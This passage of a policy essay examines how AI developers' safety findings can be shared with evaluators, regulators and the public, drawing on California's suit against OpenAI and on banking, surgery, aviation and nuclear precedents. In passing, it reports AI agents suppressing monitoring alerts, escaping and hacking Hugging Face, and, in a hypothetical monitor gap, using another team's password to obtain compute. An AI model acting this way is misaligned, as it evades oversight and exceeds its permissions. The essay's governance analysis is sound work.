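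There is no public record of anyone subpoenaing METR or Apollo for a developer's secrets, but other small AI non-profits have been subpoenaed. In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed groups that had criticised it, as part of its litigation with Musk. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI asked one of them, The Midas Project, for all its communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI said it was looking for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* reports that at least seven non-profits received subpoenas, and that Midas's founder said insurance brokers refused to cover the group after news coverage of its part in the case. An evaluator with a few dozen staff could face similar problems in a dispute between a developer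 and somebody else.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that contracts require the evaluator to tell the developer about any legal demand, unless the law forbids it, and to seek a protective order. The notice gives the developer time to object in court but doesn't guarantee that the objection will succeed.

A more reliable precaution is to give the evaluator less to hand over. The developer's lawyer may let an evaluator read the report on a company computer but not copy it, keep the evaluator's notes on the premises, or replace the report with a spoken briefing. Illinois's law lets developers impose some of these limits on auditors. These limits also make mistakes more likely, because an evaluator who works from memory can't easily check a detail weeks later.

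### When an outsider reads the lawyers' memo

Attorney–client privilege initially gives the two-page memo much stronger protection. It covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, and a court normally can't order their release. But a company usually gives up the privilege if it shows the memo to an outsider, even one who has signed an NDA. The law makes an exception for people who help the lawyers give their advice, such as an accountant who explains a company's books, but this doesn't cover an independent evaluator who plans to publish.

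A related protection covers documents prepared because of an expected lawsuit. It is harder to lose, since a company generally gives it up only by showing the document to an opponent or making it much easier for an opponent to obtain. A company might keep the protection after sharing a document with METR, but probably not after sharing it with an attorney general who is investigating the company.

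Most federal appeals courts don't let companies show privileged documents to the government and still withhold them from everyone else. The appeals court that covers California ruled this way in 2012, in *In re Pacific Pictures*, even though the government had agreed to confidentiality. A California state court had reached the same result in 2004, after the drug distributor McKesson shared an internal investigation with securities regulators and prosecutors.

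Banks have a special rule under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), which Congress passed in 2006. A bank that gives information to its supervisor as part of the supervisor's oversight doesn't waive any privilege it could claim against other people. If it shows an examiner a memo from its lawyers, for example, it can still withhold the memo from a shareholder who sues. The statute doesn't make ordinary documents privileged, so the shareholder could still demand an engineer's report from the bank.

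No such statute covers AI developers. Anthropic has compared METR's team to the examiners stationed inside large banks, but its agreement with METR excludes legally privileged material. The exclusion is sensible as long as sharing that material could expose it to every future plaintiff. But it also gives a developer a reason to run its incident investigations through its lawyers, because the developer would then have a respectable legal reason to withhold any analysis that counts as legal advice.

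### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The complaint alleges a public nuisance and unfair competition, the latter partly through misleading statements about safety. No court has ruled on the allegations.

OpenAI itself supplied one of the most damaging figures in the state's case. The company told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than it had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta's office then described the Hugging Face attack as "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", although IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were cases the company had reported, not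 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI may never have been promised secrecy for the figure, but other developers' lawyers will have noticed how the state used it.

Publishing the information wouldn't have kept it out of the case either. California's complaint also uses OpenAI's public disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that when reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less.

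Saying little has also hurt OpenAI. California Attorney General Rob Bonta served the company with a subpoena at the end of September as part of a broader inquiry into its cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). California's complaint says OpenAI provided little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*). Bonta's office says the scope of the problem is unclear because OpenAI hasn't answered its "detailed questions" (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). OpenAI denies stonewalling and points out that it has briefed the office several times and published both its own report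 and an independent one.

A cautious lawyer could take the admission about the 80 cases as a reason to volunteer less information, and the accusation of obstruction as a reason to cooperate more. A more useful lesson comes from the state's claim that OpenAI misled the public by giving assurances that its tests were under strict control while it missed signs that they weren't. An internal record is dangerous in a case like this when it differs from what the company has said publicly. A developer that publishes its monitors' failures gives plaintiffs material, but they can't then argue that it hid those failures.

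The state wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000, though courts can count violations in other ways. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits, could cost far more.

The public may also learn things from the suit that evaluators couldn't tell them. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened" (*California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). California could ask for the 61-page report on OpenAI's monitoring, of which the public has seen only a summary, or for early drafts of the Hugging Face investigation, which would show how much the investigators softened their text. Myrow adds that much depends on whether the case reaches trial,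 and a settlement could leave these documents private.

Other states have made broader demands of OpenAI. In August a coalition led by the Iowa Attorney General's Office asked the company to preserve all potentially relevant documents and not to punish staff for protected whistleblowing. Alabama then sent a subpoena whose definition of a document covers "all versions, whether draft or final" (Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026)). One of its 16 requests is for the name of everyone who has ever raised a safety concern about any model test, with no limit on dates, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Investigators want those names because these employees know where the problems are. But an engineer who learns that a written warning could put their name in a government file may give the next warning orally instead.

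### Which laws protect volunteered information?

US law already protects some security information that companies volunteer, and it does so in three main statutes.

**The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002** is in force and has no expiry date. A company can voluntarily give the federal cybersecurity agency information about the security of critical infrastructure and include a statement asking for protection. If the company submits it in good faith, federal and state records laws don't apply to the information, the submission doesn't waive privilege, and nobody may use the information directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. The incident report might qualify if the agent had broken into a hospital or a power company, but a report on a model that deceives its testers probably wouldn't.

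**The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015** is the law behind the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse. It bars lawsuits over sharing "cyber threat indicators", exempts the indicators from records requests and preserves privilege. These indicators are technical facts needed to identify a threat, such as the flaw the agent used to escape. The nine-day monitor failure would probably fall outside the definition. Congress let the act lapse in October 2025, revived it the next month and later extended it only to September 30, 2026. Information shared before a lapse stays protected, but information shared after September 30, 2026 is protected only if Congress renews the act.

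**The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022** will require companies in critical sectors to report serious cyber incidents once the cybersecurity agency's final rule takes effect. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline for that rule. The act keeps these reports, and documents created solely to prepare them, out of evidence and discovery. Governments may not use information obtained solely through a company's report to take enforcement action against it.

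The table shows what happens to both invented documents under each route, assuming that the developer keeps its originals and a plaintiff sues in a US court.

| Where the documents go | Can the public request them? | Can a plaintiff get the engineer's report? | Does the lawyers' memo stay privileged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nowhere** | No | Yes, from the developer | Yes |
| **Evaluator under an NDA** | No | Yes, from the developer or perhaps the evaluator | Probably not |
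| **CAISI** | Yes, but Exemption 4 may apply | Yes, from the developer | Probably not |
| **California, under SB 53** | No | Yes, from the developer | Probably not, if volunteered |
| **EU AI Office** | Yes, but exceptions may apply | Yes, from the developer | Uncertain |
| **Federal cybersecurity agency, under the 2002 act** | No | Not the submission; the original, yes | Yes |
| **Bank supervisor, if the company were a bank** | Generally not | Yes, from the bank | Yes |

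### Could a developer bury evidence by handing it over?

Critics of laws that protect information shared in confidence worry that companies could use them to hide evidence. For example, a developer expecting a lawsuit over an escaped AI agent could send an agency its whole file on the incident. When the plaintiff asked about the monitor that failed, the developer could reply that the information is protected. As agencies collected more information, plaintiffs could prove less in court.

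The usual reply is that a law can protect the submission without protecting the facts in it. The 2022 act shields only documents created solely for the report, and the 2002 act doesn't stop people from getting the same information by other routes. Attorney–client privilege works similarly. An engineer doesn't have to reveal what they told the company's lawyer, but can't refuse to say whether the monitor was working. In the invented case, the plaintiff couldn't get the copy sent to the agency, but could still get the original report and the monitor's logs, and question the colleague who gave the warning in April.

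This answers most of the objection, as long as the company keeps ordinary records. If it writes two vague paragraphs for its own files and puts the only candid account in the protected submission, the plaintiff can obtain only the two paragraphs. A law that protects submissions should therefore also require developers to keep their logs and a factual record of each incident.

But protecting only the submission may not reassure developers much, because an official who has read about the April warning knows whom to interview. If officials can use the submission as a lead, the company's lawyers will still see it as a risk. If they can't, the company may challenge anything officials find later by arguing that it began with the protected report. The 2022 act's ban on using information obtained "solely" through a report seems a reasonable compromise, although the two sides could still dispute what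 officials would have found anyway.

The appeals court's reasoning in the cruise-line case suggests that protection would do the most good for the lawyers' memo. A developer has to investigate an agent's escape to prevent another, so it has a strong reason to write the engineer's report even if plaintiffs may read it. It has much less need to show an evaluator the memo. Extending a rule like the banks' to approved evaluators would take little from plaintiffs, who couldn't have obtained the memo if it had stayed inside the company. It would also make privilege a weaker excuse for keeping an evaluator out of an incident investigation.

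## What happened when other industries published or protected safety findings?

The rule that lets a bank show its supervisor privileged documents is part of an older arrangement in which examiners see almost everything but keep their conclusions from the public. Aviation and nuclear power also protect candid safety information. By contrast, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates from heart surgery in the early 1990s. Some of these rules changed on a known date, so researchers could compare behaviour before and after, which nobody has yet done for frontier AI.

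### What bank examiners learn, and why banks can't publish it

US law requires supervisors to examine every bank on site at least once a year, or every 18 months for some smaller banks. Examiners grade six aspects of a bank, such as its capital and its management, and combine the grades into an overall rating from 1 (best) to 5 (Prescott and Slivinski, 2009, *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure*). Only the bank's top management learns the rating, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Should Regulators Reveal Information About Banks*. Even a bank with an excellent rating can't publish it without the supervisor's permission.

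*Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) found that public information explains about 70% of the variation in bank examiners' ratings. The rest reflects what examiners learned privately and their own judgement. When examiners had poorer access, their ratings strayed less from those predicted by public information: about 12% less when they worked off-site, and 15% less when the bank's headquarters was more than 50 miles from the Fed's office. This suggests that examiners on the premises learn things that documents don't show, though being close to a bank could also affect how sympathetic they are to it.

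#### Prescott's argument for secrecy

The economist Edward Prescott argued in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* (2008) that publishing what supervisors learn about banks would make that information harder to collect. A supervisor can't see everything in a bank, so it relies partly on what the bank tells it. A bank in trouble already has a reason to hide bad loans, because the supervisor may impose demands if the bank admits to them. If the supervisor publishes what it learns, the bank also has to worry about the market's reaction.

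In an example with invented numbers, admitting bad loans costs a bank 10, because the supervisor makes it raise capital. Hiding them costs nothing unless the supervisor finds out and imposes a penalty of 40. The bank does better by admitting the bad loans if the chance of discovery is above one in four.

Now suppose the supervisor publishes its findings, and the bad news costs the bank another 10 in lost business. Honesty now costs 20 and getting caught costs 50, so the bank is honest only if the chance of discovery is above two in five. Healthy banks have nothing to hide and share as much as before, so the information the supervisor loses is about the banks it most needs to understand.

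The supervisor could respond by checking more loan files. It could also raise the penalty from 40 to 70, which would bring the limit back to one in four. *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), a reply to Prescott, objects that Prescott left out the benefits of publication, such as investors pressuring badly run banks. It argues that where those benefits exist, the supervisor should publish ratings and punish dishonesty more severely.

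That answer works well for banks, because their supervisors can legally demand records and punish lies. It works less well for an AI evaluator that a developer has invited in. METR can't fine OpenAI for leaving out a transcript, and OpenAI can decline to invite METR again. Prescott's argument is therefore stronger for voluntary AI evaluations than for the bank examinations it was written about.

Prescott also concluded that letting banks publish their own ratings would have the same effect as making the supervisor publish them. Banks with the best ratings would publish first, and others would follow until soon only the weakest had not. Keeping ratings secret therefore requires barring banks, as well as the supervisor, from publishing them.

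AI developers are not bound by a rule like the one in banking, and one with a flattering report has a strong incentive to publicise it. A weaker developer therefore gets less protection from an evaluator's promise of secrecy than it might expect. To copy the banking rule fully, governments would have to forbid developers to publicise good results, and the public would lose much of what it now learns about AI evaluations.

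### When regulators had to publish their orders

The nearest thing to a test of Prescott's theoretical model comes from a 1989 law that made bank regulators publish their formal orders. These orders force a bank to correct serious problems, such as too little capital, and regulators had generally kept them secret. In 1985 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, proposed publishing them, but only 57 of the 768 comment letters it received were in favour. Banks warned of runs by frightened depositors. Congress made publication compulsory after a wave of failures among savings institutions.

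Kleymenova and Tomy (2019), in *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions*, compared banks that received secret orders before the change with banks that received published orders after it. They identified the secret orders from notices that regulators published when those orders ended. Deposits at banks with published orders fell by 3.2% to 7% relative to banks with secret ones, and uninsured deposits fell sharply, so the banks' warning was partly right. But banks with published orders also improved their capital ratios and asset quality, as supporters of publication had hoped.

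Publication also made regulators about five times as likely to issue an order and led them to rely more on figures that outsiders could see. A bank at the 75th percentile for bad loans was 1.27 times as likely to get an order as one at the 25th percentile under secrecy, and 1.81 times as likely under publication. The later version of the study, *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022), also reports that regulators intervened sooner, especially in counties where more people read newspapers, and that their orders became longer and contained more boilerplate.

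The shift towards public figures fits Prescott's theory, since regulators would need such figures more if banks were telling them less. But regulators may instead have preferred reasons they could defend in public. The study didn't measure what banks told their examiners, so it can't separate the two explanations. The fivefold increase may also be overstated, because secret orders that began and ended before the law left no public record. Kleymenova and Tomy limited this problem by going back only four years.

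AI evaluators could react in similar ways. An evaluator whose work is public may be quicker to criticise a developer, because readers will blame it for any failure it misses. It may also fill its reports with standard language and avoid conclusions that depend on evidence it can't show.

### What published stress tests revealed

In 2009 the Federal Reserve published confidential findings about individual banks for the first time. It had run a stress test on the 19 largest US bank holding companies to estimate how much capital each would have left after a severe recession. The results showed that ten needed more capital. Those ten and several others then raised $100 billion, according to *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2015). The Treasury had promised to provide capital to qualifying banks that couldn't raise it from investors,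 and one bank used the offer.

Prescott supported publication in this case. The test was meant to restore confidence in the banks, and secret results couldn't do that. A bank with a bad result could also recover, because it could raise the missing capital and the government backed it. An AI developer whose monitor fails a test has no such guarantee that it can fix the problem before customers leave.

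Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, economists at the New York Fed, found that investors had largely identified which banks would fall short before the test results came out, but not by how much. Banks with larger shortfalls than investors expected had larger falls in their share prices.

Flannery and colleagues studied nine dates from 2009 to 2015 on which the Fed released information about its tests of banks. Earlier studies had averaged the movements in bank shares, so a rise at one bank could cancel out a fall at another. Flannery and colleagues instead measured the size of each movement in either direction, after allowing for the wider market. Over the three days around an announcement, the shares of tested banks moved by 2.75% on average, significantly more than usual. Large banks that had not taken the test moved by 2.38%, so investors also learned something about the industry as a whole.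 But except in 2009, the cost of insuring against a tested bank's default hardly changed.

They also looked for harmful side effects of publication. They found no evidence that private analysts had stopped doing their own research, that banks had shifted towards loans that fared better in the Fed's models, or that banks had become less willing to lend to one another.

This is encouraging, but the period after 2009 was fairly calm for banks, and few failed the tests. Flannery and colleagues could see only the totals for broad types of loan, so they could have missed a bank gaming the test within one type. They also didn't test whether banks became less candid with the Fed. Candour matters less in a stress test than in an ordinary examination, because large banks must submit detailed plans and the Fed produces its own estimates.

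#### Publishing the test as well as the results

The Federal Reserve has recently moved towards revealing more about how it tests banks. In June 2026 it reported that all 32 banks in that year's stress test would stay above their minimum capital levels despite $708 billion in loan losses (Federal Reserve, 2026). It left the banks' capital requirements unchanged until 2027, when it will use models revised after public comment.

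On September 30, the Federal Reserve finalized changes to its bank stress test. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reports that the Fed will invite public comment every year on its scenarios and major changes to its models. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, voted against the changes and warned that the test would lack credibility and no longer assess the largest banks' capital effectively.

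Disclosing a test's method lets outsiders find mistakes in it, but a bank that knows exactly how the Fed estimates losses can choose assets that look safer in the test than they are. An AI developer that has seen an evaluator's questions could likewise train a model to answer them. The studies of stress tests up to 2015 mainly support publishing each firm's results, and offer much less support for giving firms the test in advance.

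### Surgeons who avoided sick patients

Firms can also respond to publication by changing what the figures measure. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate from coronary bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon usually knows more about a patient than a database records, so surgeons could improve their scores by turning away patients who were sicker than the data showed. Even with a fair adjustment, a surgeon does few enough operations that several unlucky deaths could ruin their ranking.

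Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested whether this happened. Using records from 1987 to 1994 of elderly Americans on Medicare, the public insurance scheme, they compared trends in the two states with trends elsewhere. They measured how ill patients were by their hospital spending in the year before treatment.

The study followed people who had bypass surgery and people who had heart attacks. The scorecards could affect who had surgery, because surgeons could choose their patients, but not who had a heart attack. Most people who have a heart attack go straight to a hospital. If surgeons were avoiding sick patients, the people having surgery should have become healthier while the people having heart attacks did not.

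After the scorecards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were about 4% to 5% less ill than the trend elsewhere predicted, but heart-attack patients were not. A heart-attack patient's chance of having bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from 13.1%, and all of the increase was among healthier patients. In an earlier survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the scorecards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

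The sicker patients did worse as a result. Their rate of readmission with heart failure rose about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and they had more repeat heart attacks. One version of the analysis also found more deaths among them, but another did not. Hospital spending rose for both groups. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the scorecards had made patients worse off, at least in the short run.

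Other researchers had studied the same scorecards and found a large improvement, because deaths among bypass patients fell. When Dranove and colleagues studied only people who had surgery, they also found that deaths fell, by about one percentage point within a year. They attribute this to surgeons operating on healthier people, not to better care.

The scorecards did some good. Teaching hospitals treated a larger share of the sickest patients, which suggests that people who needed the best care were more likely to find it. The study covers at most the first four years, and the researchers warn that the long-run benefits could be large if, for example, poor surgeons improve or stop operating. Because only two states published scorecards, something else that happened there at the same time could explain part of the result. However, the shift towards healthier patients remained when the researchers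 compared the two states only with their neighbours.

A developer that must publish a safety score could likewise improve the score by testing on easier tasks, without making the model any safer. The AI equivalent of the heart-attack records would be a full list of the developer's tests, including those it abandoned.

#### Reporting mistakes in confidence

Hospitals also collect confidential reports of mistakes from their staff, but these are very incomplete. In 2011 David Classen and colleagues examined 795 patient records from three American hospitals. Reviewers who searched the records for signs of harm found 354 cases in which treatment had injured a patient, while the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had recorded four.

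In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospital reporting systems captured only 14% of the harm that Medicare patients suffered. In most of the missed cases, staff hadn't thought of the event as something to report, so fear was not the main explanation.

Confidentiality can't get staff to report incidents they don't recognize. An AI developer's staff may see an agent get around a restriction, treat it as a routine bug and fix it without telling anyone. The reviewers in Classen's study found far more incidents because they read the records themselves. This supports giving AI evaluators the logs as well as the incident reports.

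### Why pilots report their mistakes to NASA

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's.

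The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. It soon recognised that pilots would hesitate to report their own mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so it arranged for NASA, which has aviation expertise but can't punish pilots, to receive the reports. The FAA funds the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in 1976.

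Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports to NASA. Each report includes a section identifying the sender, so that NASA's analysts can call with questions. The analysts then return that section, date-stamped as proof that the person reported, and remove details from the report that could identify anyone. A federal regulation forbids the FAA from using these reports for enforcement. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the sender's name attached.

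A person who reports also gets limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, such as from radar, it can still record the violation. But it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the following conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years
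- the person sent NASA a report within ten days

NASA publishes the anonymised reports in a searchable database, so the public can read what went wrong without learning who was involved. It also publishes a selection in a monthly bulletin and sends alerts about urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them. The system has received more than two million reports.

That number shows that people use the system, but not how many would report without immunity. The reports also don't measure how common a hazard is, because people choose what to send in. A pilot who knows that radar recorded an error has much more reason to report it than one whose error nobody saw.

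#### Who could play NASA's part for AI?

A system like this for AI would need a recipient that developers don't fear. CAISI doesn't regulate AI, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. METR can't punish developers, but it also can't promise them immunity from punishment by others. The California attorney general's use of OpenAI's figure of more than 80 incidents illustrates the risk of reporting to an organisation that can also sue.

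Removing names would also protect an AI developer much less than it protects a pilot. Thousands of crews could have flown too low on a given approach, but only a few companies could have had 1,200 agents exchanging messages on a shared board. If NASA's analysts removed enough detail to hide the company, other developers might not learn how to prevent the same failure.

Anonymity could work better for individual employees at a large developer. But the aviation immunity binds only the FAA, so an airline can still discipline a pilot under its own rules. An equivalent promise from an AI regulator would not have protected the three researchers OpenAI dismissed. A reporting system for AI staff would also have to limit how their employer could punish them for reporting.

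### Grades that only nuclear executives see

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 convinced American utilities that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. By the end of that year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because of this shared danger.

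A team that includes experienced staff from other companies visits each plant about every two years. The team watches operators at work, interviews staff and compares the plant with the industry's own standards, which go beyond the legal minimum. The institute then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It gives the company a detailed report but doesn't publish the report or the grade.

The institute can't fine a company or close a plant, so it relies on pressure from peers and the industry's mutual insurer. Rees describes annual meetings at which the institute showed chief executives each other's grades. An executive whose plant had a poor grade had to face peers whose businesses would suffer if that plant had an accident. The insurer requires membership of the institute and considers its evaluations when setting premiums.

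A government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also backs up INPO. It has inspectors at every plant and can order a plant to shut down. In March 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had slept on duty in the control room. For years, INPO had privately urged the plant's owner to improve. Early in 1988 it sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and the chairman and the president soon left. INPO's private pressure seems to have worked only after the regulator acted publicly.

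The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports on safety events on the condition that they stay private. A group called the Critical Mass Energy Project requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, but in 1992 a federal appeals court let the commission withhold them. The court reasoned that the government would get less information in future if it released material that companies had volunteered and wouldn't normally publish.

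It is hard to say how much safer the grades have made nuclear power. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the decades after 1979, but the regulator also became stricter and plants gained experience. Peer review has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Both the institute and the regulator had inspected the plant regularly while the steel corroded.

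#### Would competitors inspect one another?

Most American utilities had their own territories when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), so a company lost little by showing a neighbour how it ran its reactor. Frontier AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and an engineer from one company could learn a lot by inspecting another's training methods. In 2011, the US commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered a body like INPO for oil companies, and noted that fear of revealing secrets to competitors could make it harder to create. Independent evaluators avoid part of this problem, but a chief executive may care less about their opinion than about that of other chief executives.

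*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes an exchange that reveals less. Developers would report risks, incidents and safeguards to the government and to one another, but commercially sensitive details about training would go only to the government. Only developers that contributed would receive the others' reports, which gives them a reason to take part. That reason is weakest for the company with the most advanced model, because it would often encounter dangers before its competitors and so have more to tell them than to learn from them.

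### How far do these cases carry over to AI?

Confidentiality and publication had different effects partly because the industries themselves were different. The table compares them with frontier AI in the United States.

| | Did firms or staff have to share? | Who could punish them? | How many were there? | Could the public check the outcome in other ways? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bank examinations** | Yes | Bank supervisors | Over 4,000 banks today | Partly, from published accounts and bank failures |
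| **Bank stress tests** | Yes | The Federal Reserve, by limiting dividends | 19 companies in 2009; 32 in 2026 | Partly, from published accounts and market prices |
| **Surgery scorecards** | Yes | Mainly patients and referring doctors, by going elsewhere | A few dozen hospitals in each state | Yes, from records of deaths and readmissions |
| **Aviation reports** | No | The FAA, but not NASA | Hundreds of thousands of pilots, plus other staff | Yes, from public accident investigations |
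| **Nuclear peer ratings** | Not by law, but every operator takes part | The regulator directly; peers and the insurer through pressure | A few dozen companies | Partly, from the regulator's reports and emergency shutdowns |
| **Frontier AI in the US** | Mostly not | State attorneys general; sometimes federal agencies | Fewer than ten leading developers | Partly for released models; hardly at all for internal ones |

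The evidence in favour of publication comes from industries in which firms couldn't refuse to hand over the underlying information. Banks, for example, have to take stress tests even if they dislike the publicity. The closest match in AI is the EU's Code of Practice, which requires developers that sign it to give the AI Office an unredacted report. The banking studies give some reason to think that the EU could publish more of each report without losing access. They provide little evidence about what would happen if California required the publication of findings from evaluators that developers can turn away.

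Charnock and colleagues cite nuclear power and banking, where inspectors work on site, as precedents for embedded evaluation. But those inspectors have a legal right to enter that AI evaluators lack. Until evaluators have that right, aviation reporting and nuclear peer review are better precedents, and both keep their most sensitive information confidential.

Both, however, rely on regulators' power to punish as well as on goodwill. A pilot gains from immunity because the FAA could otherwise suspend the pilot's licence. A utility listens to its peers partly because the regulator could close its plant. An American AI developer has less to fear from staying silent, so a promise of confidentiality gives it less reason to share information. Penalties for serious failures, reduced for companies that report them promptly, could create a similar incentive, but they would have to be much larger than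 those in SB 53.

The small number of AI developers makes it harder to learn what works. Dranove and colleagues had records on nearly 1.8 million heart-attack patients and could compare two states with the rest of the country. If five AI developers shared less after a new law, each might have had its own reason, such as a lawsuit or a change of management, and there would be too few companies to tell statistically whether the law was responsible.

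The most worrying difference is in what the public can see without the companies' help. People can find out that an airliner has crashed or a nuclear plant has shut down in an emergency without seeing the pilot's confidential report or the plant's secret grade, so they can notice if confidential oversight is failing. The victim of the July break-in could also see that something had happened, but an AI agent that switches off a monitor inside its own developer's systems leaves no trace outsiders can find. If a government built a confidential reporting system for such events, it would have to publish at least a reliable count of them before anyone could tell whether the system was making AI safer.

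## How can findings be divided among the public, regulators and evaluators?

Tiered reporting gives the public, regulators and evaluators different versions of the same findings, with the most sensitive details going to the fewest people. It is meant to give the public more information than a count of incidents would, without exposing secrets. A published count would show whether failures were becoming more common, but not how serious they were or whether anyone had fixed the causes.

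### A gap in the monitoring

A hypothetical finding makes the possible designs easier to compare. A developer's AI agents take 50,000 actions a day inside the company, and a separate model monitors those actions for signs of danger. An evaluator reading the internal logs discovers that for 20 days in March, the monitor received no actions from agents started by other agents. It missed 2,000 actions a day, or 40,000 in all.

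The developer repairs the fault and runs the monitor on the old records. Staff check the alarms and find two real problems, both involving an agent that had used another team's password to get extra computing power. The company's routine log deletion has erased the records for three of the 20 days, so nobody can check the other 6,000 actions.

The developer had told the public that it monitored more than 99% of its agents' activity. That is still true for the whole quarter, because monitoring missed only 0.9% of 4.5 million actions. But during the 20 days, coverage was 96%, and the affected agents were not monitored at all.

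### Four levels of public disclosure

Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, describe four levels of public disclosure for embedded evaluations. The developer receives the full findings at every level.

| Level | What the evaluator publishes | What readers learn about the gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | No sign that a review took place | Nothing |
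| **Statement** | The developer's name, and the review's purpose and dates | Somebody reviewed the company's monitoring in April |
| **Summary** | Scope, main findings, access, limitations and recommendations | The monitor missed some agents for 20 days, and the developer has repaired it |
| **Detailed report** | All of this, plus methods, evidence, open questions and the terms of the review | How many actions it missed, what the agents did, which records are missing, and how the evaluator found out |

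A summary is easier to check for secrets than a detailed report, but the two sides may disagree about what it should include. Charnock and colleagues warn of pressure to leave out near misses because they did no harm. In the invented case, the developer could use that argument to leave out the two stolen passwords, although they are the best evidence that the gap mattered.

GovAI's paper also considers an exit clause, which would let the developer block publication of the findings as long as the public still learns the review's purpose and dates. Such a clause might persuade a hesitant developer to take part. If only the purpose and dates were published, readers who knew about the clause could infer that the findings were bad, as buyers do when a seller stays silent about a product's quality, while readers who didn't know about it might be reassured. An evaluator that accepts an exit clause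 should therefore disclose it publicly before the review begins.

Charnock and colleagues recommend quarterly detailed reports, which would match the default schedule for internal-use summaries under California's SB 53. A regular schedule also suits this kind of finding better than a report tied to a model's release, because the gap in March was unrelated to a release and staff rushing to launch a model have little time to write about old faults.

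The developer would then publish a response stating which recommendations it accepts, when it will carry them out, and why it rejects the others. Serious problems that it leaves unresolved would go to its board. If the board also failed to resolve them, the evaluator could write a "largely unredacted" report for a government body. The contract would have to specify which body would receive the report, how serious a problem must be to justify one, and what the evaluator would still redact. The GovAI paper concedes that developers may refuse such a term while reviews are voluntary.

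### Different facts for different readers

GovAI's four levels differ in how much the public sees. Kolt and colleagues proposed an exchange that instead divides information by subject. Only the government would see commercially sensitive training details, while independent experts from universities and civil society would receive much the same safety information as the participating developers.

For biology, a list of the scientific papers and data used in training would go only to the government. The results of tests of whether the model can help make a dangerous pathogen would go to all three groups. Recipients would have to show they could keep such material secure, and a developer could send the most dangerous parts only to the agencies that need them.

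The gap in the monitoring would count as a failed safeguard, so rival developers would hear about it and could look for the same fault in their own systems. This is an advantage over a confidential report to one regulator. But Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between subjects is blurred. An explanation of why the monitor missed some agents might also show rivals how the company organises its agents to get more work out of them.

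Kolt and colleagues suggest several ways to make developers take part honestly. Developers could pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they report in good faith. A law could protect them from liability for what they report and punish deliberate or careless misreporting.

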